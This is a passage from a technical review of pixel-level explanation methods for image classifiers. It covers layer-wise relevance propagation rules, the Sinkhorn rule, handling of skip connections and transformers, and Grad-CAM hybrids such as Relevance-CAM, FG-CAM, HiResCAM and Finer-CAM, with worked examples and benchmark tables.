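"Residual term" has several meanings in this literature. One is the remainder of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and derivatives there. Montavon and colleagues derived the $z^+$ rule from such an expansion, keeping only the first-order terms. Gu and colleagues proved that including the higher-order terms yields the same rules, which suggests that omitting them does not cause the edge emphasis or loss of resolution.

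A single ReLU unit without a bias shows why. Take its relevance to be its own value:

$$R_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij}\Big)$$

The expansion starts from a root point, a nearby input at which this value is zero. To find one, lower every input that has a positive weight by the same fraction $t$ and leave the others alone. The sum reaches zero when $t = R_j / \sum_{i'} x_{i'} w^+_{i'j}$. Each input's first-order term is its weight times the distance it moved:

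$$w_{ij}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = t\, x_i w^+_{ij} = \frac{x_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w^+_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For unit Q, which has the value 3, the $z^+$ rule uses a root point that lowers pixel B from 2 to 0.5 and leaves pixel A at 1. B's change of 1.5 times its weight of 2 is 3, so B gets all the relevance. The second- and higher-order terms are zero because a ReLU unit is linear between the root point and the actual input. The choice of root point affects the map, since a different choice leads to a different rule.

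The argument treats one layer at a time and assumes that a unit's relevance is its activation times a constant. Gibaru and Nyiri show that this holds for the original rule on networks such as VGG16 as long as the same units stay active. For the $z^+$ rule, the factor changes with the image because it includes, for each unit along the way, the fraction of the positive input that remains after subtracting the negative input, which is 3/4 for unit Q. An exact expansion through several layers would therefore have a remainder. Nothing suggests that this remainder would favour flat areas over edges, but the single-layer proof does not rule out an effect.

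### Relevance that ends on the biases

Biases account for a much larger residual, since they can take a share of the relevance before it reaches the picture. Gibaru and Nyiri measured this share on VGG16 for several rules and assessed each rule's quality by faithfulness and localisation. For faithfulness, they blurred 16 × 16 pixel patches from the most to the least relevant, then in the opposite order, and took the area between the two curves of the network's output. For localisation, they used 200 photographs of cats and dogs with exact outlines.

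| | Share of the score on biases | Faithfulness | Share of relevance on the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 |
| Signed Sinkhorn rule | 40% | 0.427 | 0.820 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 |
| $z^+$ rule | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 |
| Activity-weighted rule | 10% | 0.419 | 0.785 |
| Sinkhorn rule | 9% | 0.329 | 0.642 |
| Random map | | −0.001 | 0.577 |

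The activity-weighted rule is an $\alpha\beta$ rule in which $\alpha$ is each unit's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, so more active units send more of their relevance to positive contributions.

For Gradient × Input, the pixels' positive and negative values largely cancel in the total, so the 92 per cent does not mean that the pixels hardly matter. The other rows show that a small bias share does not guarantee a good map. The two rules that leave the least relevance on biases locate the animal worse than the $z^+$ rule, and the best localisation occurs at a bias share of 32 per cent.

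Giving the biases' share of the relevance back to the pixels would also do little to reduce the emphasis on edges. For example, a filter (−1, 0, +1) with a bias of 0.1 outputs 1.1 on a strong edge with pixels (0, 0, 1). On a flat dark patch, where every pixel is 0.1, it outputs 0.1, all from the bias. If the relevance these two units receive is proportional to their outputs and the bias receives its share, the third pixel gets 1 at the edge and 0.05 on the flat patch. If the bias is ignored, as Gu and colleagues do, the pixel gets 1.1 and 0.1. The edge is still eleven times as bright, because the two units' relevance already differed by that factor before it was divided among the pixels and the bias.

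### The Sinkhorn rule

The Sinkhorn rule, which Gibaru and Nyiri introduced, tests the idea of accounting for more of the score in another way. Ordinary rules work from the top down. Each unit divides its relevance in proportion to the contributions it received, without regard to the layers further below. The Sinkhorn rule considers all layers together. It looks for a set of flows $f_{ij}$, the relevance passing from unit $j$ to unit $i$, that stays as close as possible to the positive contributions on every connection:

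$$\min_f \sum_{i,j} \left( f_{ij} \log \frac{f_{ij}}{z^+_{ij}} - f_{ij} + z^+_{ij} \right)$$

The flows must conserve relevance at every hidden unit and add up to the class score at the output. The solution has the form $f_{ij} = z^+_{ij}\, \varphi_j / \varphi_i$, where each unit has one positive factor $\varphi$. An algorithm adjusts these factors one at a time until relevance balances at every unit. On VGG16 this takes 22 seconds per picture, compared with 0.16 seconds for the $z^+$ rule.

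In the example by Gibaru and Nyiri, one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden units, which contribute 4 and 1 to a score of 5. The $z^+$ rule uses the contributions in the last layer and sends 4 points through the first unit and 1 through the second. The Sinkhorn rule also uses the equal contributions in the lower layer and sends 3.33 and 1.67.

Activity in the lower layers thus affects both how much relevance arrives there and how the units there divide it. If those layers respond mainly to edges and textures, the maps should follow edges and textures more closely. Gibaru and Nyiri report that they do, but they judged this by looking at the maps and did not measure it. Only 64 per cent of the relevance fell on the animal. The animals filled about 58 per cent of the pictures, so a random map would score almost as well. The rule that assigned the smallest share of relevance to biases therefore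 gave maps with more emphasis on edges and worse localisation.

Another weakness of the rule is that its results depend on how hidden units are scaled. Multiplying a hidden unit's value by nine and dividing its outgoing weights by nine leaves the network's output unchanged. In the example, however, doing this to the first hidden unit raises its Sinkhorn flow from 3.33 to 4.29, while the $z^+$ rule still assigns it 4.

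The signed version in the table starts from the flows of the $z^+$ rule and adds negative contributions as counter-evidence. Its faithfulness and localisation are close to those of the $z^+$ rule, and it takes 93 seconds per picture. Neither version made the pixel ranking depend on the class. The faithfulness test could not have detected a change in edge emphasis, because it sums relevance over patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and the position of a line inside a patch does not affect the sum.

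### Skip connections

Skip connections, also called residual connections, have nothing to do with a remainder. Relevance that reaches the sum of a skip connection and its block of layers has two ways down. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, divide it by the size of the two terms. If unit $i$ of the sum has relevance $R_i$, the skip connection supplied $s_i$ and the block supplied $m_i$, then the skip connection receives

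$$R_i\, \frac{|s_i|}{|s_i| + |m_i|}$$

and the block receives the rest. Suppose the terms are 6 and −2 and the relevance is 8. The skip connection gets 6 points and the block gets 2. The original proportional rule would give them 12 and −4, since the terms add up to 4. The new division always conserves relevance and never changes its sign. The price is that a block that lowered the sum gets credit as if it had raised it.

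Otsuki and colleagues use the $z^+$ rule in the other layers. They found that the resulting maps concentrated too much relevance in irrelevant places, so they divided the range of values into eight steps and rounded each pixel to a step. The rounding discards differences within a step, including some of the map's fine detail. On ResNet-50, with ImageNet and a dataset of 200 bird species, the method scored higher than ordinary LRP and Grad-CAM on insertion minus deletion. Part of the gain could come from the rounding, which could be applied to any map. Tests of simpler variants also supported the division by size and the use of the skip connections. Otsuki and colleagues compared the maps by eye and did not measure edge emphasis.

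Skip connections should slow the loss of class information. In the earlier two-unit example, each layer multiplied the gap between two classes by 0.3. If half the relevance bypasses each layer unchanged, the factor becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. After three layers, 27 per cent of the gap remains instead of 2.7 per cent. But ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, and $0.65^{16}$ is about 0.001, so the gap still almost disappears. The similarity scores for the $z^+$ rule are consistent with this, since the score on ResNet-50 (0.93) is only slightly lower than on VGG-16 (1.00). Edge emphasis should change even less, because no skip connection in ResNet-50 bypasses the first convolutional layer.

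On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the $z^+$ rule lost a median of 45 per cent of the score. Gibaru and Nyiri stopped the loss with an exception for sums whose terms are both negative, where the relevance now follows the negative contributions instead of disappearing. The repaired rule conserves the score and reached a faithfulness of 0.216. The activity-weighted rule did better, at 0.249. When the network was shown only the most relevant tenth of the pixels on a blurred background, it recognised 47 per cent of the photographs with the activity-weighted rule and 41 per cent with the repaired $z^+$ rule. Using $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ also conserved the total, but only because positive and negative relevance cancelled, and their absolute values added up to 21 times the score.

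These results show that a rule can recover nearly half of the score in a modern network, and that the choice of rule still matters afterwards. They do not show whether the recovered relevance falls on edges or on the surfaces between them.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer turns each square patch of the picture into a list of numbers called a token, and its layers exchange information between tokens. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a grid of 14 × 14 tokens, the same size as the last convolutional grid of VGG16. Many explanation methods for these networks assign one value to each token and enlarge the resulting grid, so their maps have the same limited resolution as Grad-CAM's.

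Vukadin and colleagues propagated relevance through every operation of one such network, ViT-Base, down to the pixels. The patch grid was visible in the maps, but they also showed detail inside each patch. The maps looked sharp even with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, which gave a grid of only 49 cells.

The value of this detail depends on the measure used. Vukadin and colleagues designed a combined score that multiplies the grid test by a measure of consistency under masking. On ImageNet, their method scored 0.075, or 0.041 when it stopped at the patches, and Grad-CAM scored 0.024. Grad-CAM did better on the standard removal test, where a lower network output after removal is better. The output was 0.317 for Grad-CAM and 0.457 for their method. Grad-CAM also placed a larger share of relevance on the right photographs in a grid, 0.913 against 0.826.

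The last step to the pixels works much as it does in VGG16. All of a patch's relevance arrives at one token, and the bottom layer divides it among the patch's pixels in proportion to their values and the positive weights of its filters. The class can change which numbers in the token carry relevance, and therefore which filters distribute it, so some detail inside a patch could be specific to the class. But bright pixels under positive weights receive more relevance for every class, and none of these scores separates that fixed pattern from detail that changes with the class.

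## Experiments that combine Grad-CAM with relevance propagation

Grad-CAM separates classes well at the last convolutional layer but cannot trace the result back to the pixels, while relevance propagation produces pixel-level maps that contain little class information. Two hybrid methods are meant to combine these strengths. Relevance-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's weighted sum of feature maps but calculates the weights from relevance. FG-CAM (fine-grained CAM) keeps Grad-CAM's weights and uses propagation rules to carry the weighted feature maps down to the pixels.

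### Relevance as a weight for feature maps

Grad-CAM's formula works at any convolutional layer, but its maps get worse at shallow ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, blame the gradients, which become noisy and discontinuous on their way down through many layers. They also object that a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature map, not how much the feature map contributed. Their method replaces the gradient in four steps:

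1. Put CLRP's starting signal on the output units.
2. Propagate it by the $z^+$ rule down to the chosen layer, and stop there.
3. Add up the relevance $R^k_{ij}$ over all positions of each feature map $k$ to get one weight per feature map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them up.

$$L^c = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{i,j} R^k_{ij}\Big) A^k$$

The contrastive start matters because plain LRP would give nearly the same weights for every class. But step 3 discards all the location information in the relevance. Suppose a feature map for stripes has the value 3 on a zebra and 2 on a striped fence, and all 5 units of its relevance lie on the zebra. The weight is 5, so the map gets 15 on the zebra and 10 on the fence, even though the fence had no relevance.

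Lee and colleagues used Average Drop to compare the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, again keeping the top-ranked half of each picture. Score-CAM, one of the methods in the table, masks the picture with each feature map and uses the network's response as that map's weight.

| Average Drop (lower is better) | ResNet-50, 28 × 28 cells | ResNet-50, 7 × 7 cells | VGG16, 28 × 28 cells | VGG16, 7 × 7 cells |
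|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 23.1 | 85.4 | 23.2 |
| Score-CAM | 56.6 | 21.9 | 76.1 | 21.2 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.0 | 21.5 | 72.3 | 22.4 |

The choice of weights hardly matters at the last layer. At the finer grid, Relevance-CAM is clearly the best of the three on ResNet-50, but its loss of probability is almost twice as large as at 7 × 7 cells. On VGG16 it is nearly as bad as the others. Its localisation worsens less at finer grids. At the shallowest stage of ResNet-50, with 56 × 56 cells, its overlap with the object's bounding box (shared area divided by the area the two cover together) was 0.30, compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM. Both scored 0.34 at the last layer.

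Average Drop itself is a weak measure. Domeniconi and colleagues built images of coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds unrelated to the class, so they knew where the evidence lay. Of the metrics they compared, Average Drop had the lowest correlation with how well a map matched that evidence. Their version of Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, so a map of all ones gets a perfect score. Lee and colleagues keep a fixed half of the image, which prevents this, so the criticism applies only partly to their results.

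Lee and colleagues also conclude that the shallow layers of ResNet-50 extract class-specific features, because their maps for "zebra" and "elephant" marked different animals even at the shallowest stage. If these layers detected only edges and textures, they argue, no choice of weights could produce such maps. They overlook that a general texture can belong to just one object in a given picture. A filter for black and white stripes can separate a zebra from an elephant without encoding either animal. In another of their pictures, the shallowest map for "magpie" marked both the bird and the bar it was sitting on. They suggest that this is because magpies in the training photographs often sit on branches, but the same filters may respond to both the bird and the bar.

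Relevance-CAM doesn't propagate relevance below the chosen layer, so it avoids the sketch of the input image that the $z^+$ rule produces there. This does little to reduce edge emphasis at a shallow layer, because the feature maps that Relevance-CAM adds up are themselves largely maps of edges and textures.

### Carrying Grad-CAM's feature maps to the pixels

FG-CAM, by Qiu and colleagues, works in the opposite order. It first applies Grad-CAM at the top of the convolutional layers, where Grad-CAM works best, and refines the result from there. On VGG16 it starts after the fifth pooling layer, with 512 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells.

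The first step multiplies each feature map by its Grad-CAM weight:

$$I^k_{ij} = \alpha^c_k\, A^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM would add up the 512 products, but FG-CAM keeps them separate because each belongs to a different set of units with different connections to the layer below. The second step treats every value $I^k_{ij}$ as relevance and divides it among the units below by the $z^+$ rule, layer after layer. This can stop at any layer or continue to the pixels, with the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule for the last step. The third step adds up the feature maps at that layer, or the three colour values at each pixel, and applies a ReLU. The weights can come from any CAM method, and Qiu and colleagues also tested a version with Score-CAM's weights.

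The pixel values do not add up to the class score, unlike those of an LRP map, because the products that enter at the top do not add up to it either.

FG-CAM is closely related to the composites that use the original proportional rule in the fully connected layers and the $z^+$ rule below. In a network like VGG16, the original rule gives every unit a relevance equal to its activation times the gradient of the class score, so the relevance at the last convolutional layer is $\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}$ in such a composite. FG-CAM uses the same product but averages the gradient over the whole feature map. Both avoid the $z^+$ rule in the fully connected layers, where it loses most of the class information. Qiu and colleagues compared FG-CAM only with LRP that uses the $z^+$ rule throughout, so their tests do not show whether it improves on a composite.

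### Denoising by singular value decomposition

Since one weight applies to a whole feature map, some background cells also get small positive values, which propagation spreads over many pixels. To suppress these values, Qiu and colleagues filter the products before propagation. They write the products as a matrix with one row per feature map and one column per cell (512 by 49 for VGG16), and subtract each row's mean from that row. They then apply singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into a sum of patterns ordered by strength. Each pattern consists of one spatial arrangement and one list of amounts for the feature maps. They rebuild the matrix from the strongest 10 per cent of the patterns, about five.

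With three feature maps and three cells, the effect is easy to follow:

| | Products | After subtracting the mean | After keeping the strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 5, 1, 0 | 3, −1, −2 | 3, −1, −2 |
| Feature map 2 | 10, 2, 0 | 6, −2, −4 | 6, −2, −4 |
| Feature map 3 | 1.2, 0, 1.8 | 0.2, −1, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum | 16.2, 3, 1.8 | 9.2, −4, −5.2 | 9, −3, −6 |

The pattern shared by the first two rows remains, but the third row, which has a weak pattern of its own, disappears. The two faint cells are now negative, so the final ReLU will tend to set them to zero.

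Most of that comes from subtracting the mean. Every row now sums to zero, and dropping the weaker patterns doesn't change this. If biases are ignored, the pixel values before the ReLU also sum to zero, as in CLRP and SGLRP. The ReLU therefore again discards half of the map's total absolute value.

### FG-CAM at three depths

Qiu and colleagues tested FG-CAM against Grad-CAM and LayerCAM after the fourth, third and second pooling layers of VGG16. LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LayerCAM*, gives every position its own weight, namely the gradient there if it is positive and zero otherwise:

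$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \max\Big(0, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The table gives insertion minus deletion and Average Drop. "FG-Grad-CAM" is FG-CAM with Grad-CAM's weights.

| | 14 × 14 cells | 28 × 28 cells | 56 × 56 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insertion minus deletion (higher is better)** | | | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.285 | 0.109 | 0.064 |
| LayerCAM | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.429 |
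| FG-Grad-CAM | 0.506 | 0.498 | 0.494 |
| **Average Drop (lower is better)** | | | |
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
| LayerCAM | 24.3 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| FG-Grad-CAM | 18.7 | 19.6 | 19.7 |

The gap between 0.494 and 0.064 is weak evidence about Grad-CAM as people use it. Every column applies Grad-CAM outside its intended last layer, while FG-Grad-CAM takes its weights from that layer and only displays the result at a finer layer. The fair baseline would be an ordinary Grad-CAM map enlarged to the size of the picture, which Qiu and colleagues do not report. Lee and colleagues measured an Average Drop of 23.2 for such a map on the same type of network. The two studies differ in details, since one found 85.4 and the other 72.9 for Grad-CAM at 28 × 28 cells, but FG-Grad-CAM's advantage over ordinary Grad-CAM is probably a few points rather than sixty.

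The comparison with LayerCAM is fairer, and FG-Grad-CAM does better at every depth. But it leaves out the merging step in LayerCAM, since Jiang and colleagues meant users to combine coarse and fine maps from several layers into one. LayerCAM is weakest when it uses a single map from a shallow layer. According to *Region-CAM* (2025), these maps contain noise that can make the highlighted area inaccurate.

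LayerCAM and FG-Grad-CAM did well at the same VGG16 layer where Relevance-CAM scored poorly, with Average Drops of 27.3 and 19.6. Lee and colleagues attributed Relevance-CAM's poor score to the network's intermediate layers extracting too few class-specific features. Since the other two methods treat positions within a feature map differently, the score is more likely due to Relevance-CAM's use of a single weight for each feature map.

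### Scores at the pixels

When propagated back to the pixels, FG-Grad-CAM scored 0.521 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.454 for LRP. Its Average Drop was 16.8, and only its denoised version had a lower one. The share of its values inside the object's bounding box was 0.495, slightly more than LRP's 0.484 but less than CLRP's. Denoising raised that share to 0.655.

Denoising improved insertion slightly, from 0.608 to 0.614, but worsened deletion from 0.087 to 0.113, as one would expect from a map that sums to zero. The difference between the two scores fell to 0.501. Subtracting other classes in CLRP also improved insertion and worsened deletion, but the deletion score worsened far more. Average Drop improved slightly with denoising, to 16.1, but did not improve with CLRP. Subtracting a feature map's average seems to remove less of the object than subtracting another class does.

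Qiu and colleagues emphasise that resolution hardly affects FG-CAM's performance. From 14 × 14 cells to 224 × 224 pixels, the number of values grows 256-fold, but insertion minus deletion rises only from 0.506 to 0.521. This could also mean that the fine detail, though harmless, adds little information about what the network used.

The FG-CAM paper shows by example that the maps change with the class. In a photograph of a dog and another object, plain LRP gave the dog the higher values even though the target class was the other object, and FG-CAM removed the dog from the map. The paper did not measure class dependence by swapping the target class.

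### The same route to the pixels

Qiu and colleagues used the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the pixels and the $z^+$ rule in the other layers for FG-CAM, LRP, CLRP and SGLRP. On a given picture, all four methods therefore share the same kernel from the top of the convolutional part down, but FG-CAM changes the input to that kernel.

In the cat and dog example from the first section, the top left cell of the first feature map had the value 4, with a weight of 0.5 for "cat" and −0.1 for "dog". FG-CAM therefore sends down 2 points for "cat" and −0.4 for "dog". Suppose the $z^+$ rule passes three quarters of this to the animal's outline and one quarter to its fur. The outline then gets 1.5 and the fur 0.5 for "cat", and they get −0.3 and −0.1 for "dog". The class changes the sign and size of these values, and the ReLU will remove the cat from the dog's map. But the outline's value is three times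 the fur's for both classes.

FG-CAM should therefore depend on the class much more than plain LRP does, but retain the cause of edge emphasis. This is an inference from the rules, as Qiu and colleagues did not test for edge emphasis. They note that the box test cannot accurately show whether a map fits the edge of an object, so the 0.655 result does not establish whether FG-CAM emphasizes edges.

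The hybrid also gains little effective resolution. Its class information enters on a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide, which is coarser than the 14 × 14 grid of Grad-CAM applied before the last pooling layer. Class detail finer than a cell could come only from differences between feature maps at the same cell, and the repeated sharing of relevance in the layers below tends to reduce these differences.

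### When Grad-CAM marks places the network ignored

A hybrid also inherits the faults of the method that supplies its class information. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) argues that Grad-CAM can highlight places the network did not use, because it averages the gradient over each feature map.

Take a feature map with the value 4 at two positions, and let the gradient of the class score be 1 at the first and 0 at the second. The second position has no influence on the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and gives both positions 2. HiResCAM, the replacement that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each value by its own gradient and gives them 4 and 0:

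$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

If a network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the gradients are that layer's weights. The values of the HiResCAM map then add up to the class score, apart from the bias, and each value is exactly what its position contributed. This is not guaranteed for VGG16, which has three fully connected layers. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each feature map before a final layer, so the gradient is the same at every position. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give identical maps for these networks, and the objection does not apply.

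To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without averaging. On Pascal VOC, the distance between the Grad-CAM map and the contributions of each position was above zero for all 20 classes. HiResCAM's distance of zero was proved rather than measured, because its map is the reference for the comparison. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had used the heart and body wall to identify lung abnormalities, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

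Grad-CAM nevertheless overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects, at 31.8 against 29.1 per cent on the ResNet. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps side by side and judged Grad-CAM's to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object must never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. Their result gives some support to this, because the averaging that makes Grad-CAM less accurate about the network also helps it fill out the object.

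Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, provide independent evidence on a network much closer to VGG16. They removed the last pooling layer and permanently set to zero all weights from the lower nine rows of the 14 × 14 grid to the first fully connected layer, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the picture, could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly. They then showed it pictures of two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower animal in those bottom rows.

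Each map's score is the L2 norm of its values in that strip divided by the L2 norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 per cent on pictures spliced from two photographs and 21.6 per cent on generated ones, while HiResCAM scored 0 on both. A perfectly even map would score about 49 per cent, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part, but it still marked an animal that the network could not see.

HiResCAM made the opposite error, blanking the lower 61 per cent of the picture when only 24 per cent had no effect on the network's output. The cells in the upper five rows depend on wide windows of pixels that extend well below them, and enlarging the map does not account for this. A result that is exact for a layer's cells can therefore be wrong for the pixels.

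FG-Grad-CAM starts from the averaged weights, so on this network its map should also show the unseen animal, in finer lines. Starting from HiResCAM's products and propagating them down by the $z^+$ rule should avoid both errors, because the blind cells would have zero relevance and relevance from the upper cells could reach the lower parts of their windows. Apart from the treatment of biases, this procedure is the same as the composite that uses the original rule in the fully connected layers.

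### Finer maps without relevance propagation

In their review of class activation mapping, Eshghi and colleagues count LayerCAM among the most influential methods for finer maps. They also single out three others. Poly-CAM merges early and late layers and remains competitive on insertion and deletion. F-CAM trains a decoder to enlarge the map, which improves the boundaries but makes the result depend on the decoder as well as the original classifier. GFR-CAM produces several complementary maps for one picture and can reveal secondary objects or parts. The review covers IEEE, ACM, Elsevier and Springer venues, so its search excluded FG-CAM, an AAAI paper. They include Relevance-CAM but note that its maps depend on the choice of propagation rule.

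Eshghi and colleagues do not rank these methods, because their authors tested them on different layers, with different thresholds and ways of hiding pixels. They also warn that a finer map may only show the wrong evidence in more detail.

RefineCAM, a more recent method by Domeniconi and colleagues, merges layers by enlarging the maps from a shallow layer and all the chosen deeper layers, then multiplying them pixel by pixel. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. They scored the method with a combination of a removal test, a measure of compactness and a measure of stability, with 1 the best score. On ResNet18, refining raised the score of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, from 0.37 to 0.51, but raised LayerCAM only from 0.52 to 0.55 and lowered Guided Grad-CAM from 0.51 to 0.44. Multiplying the maps cannot restore anything missing from one of them, and the fine detail still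 comes from a shallow layer that responds to edges and textures.

Finer-CAM stands out in the review for a different reason: it changes the question instead of the grid. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, observe that Grad-CAM maps for two similar birds, such as the blue grosbeak and the grandala, are almost identical, because the blue body raises both scores. They therefore explain the difference between the target's score and that of a similar class $d$:

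$$y^c - \gamma\, y^d, \qquad \text{which gives the weights} \qquad \alpha^c_k - \gamma\, \alpha^d_k$$

By default $\gamma$ is 0.6, and they average the result over the three most similar classes. For the two birds, the map moves from the body to the wings, where the species differ.

Finer-CAM's subtraction resembles that of CLRP and SGLRP but is only partial. In the earlier example, stripes, body and trunk contributed (2, 6, 0) to the zebra score and (0, 6, 2) to the elephant score. Full subtraction reduces the body's contribution to 0, whereas subtraction with $\gamma = 0.6$ gives (2, 2.4, −1.2), so the body keeps 2.4 of its 6 points. Finer-CAM also subtracts the weights before the ReLU, whereas subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps, with their negative values already removed, gave noisy results.

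On a dataset of 200 bird species, Finer-CAM raised the share of Grad-CAM's values inside the bounding box from 0.582 to 0.629, and LayerCAM's from 0.625 to 0.682. On cars, Grad-CAM's share rose only from 0.561 to 0.565. Deletion scores hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues respond that deletion measures only the target class, and propose measuring how much more the target's probability falls than that of the most similar class when the top 5 per cent of pixels are hidden. On the birds, this difference rose from 0.101 to 0.112. The measure favours their method because it scores the same difference that Finer-CAM explains, which they acknowledge for comparisons with the second most probable class.

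FG-CAM could take its weights from Finer-CAM as easily as from Grad-CAM. The pixel map would then concentrate on the features that distinguish two similar birds, but the relevance of a feature such as the wing would still be distributed to the pixels in the same $z^+$ shares, and the wing's outline would still be brighter than its surface.
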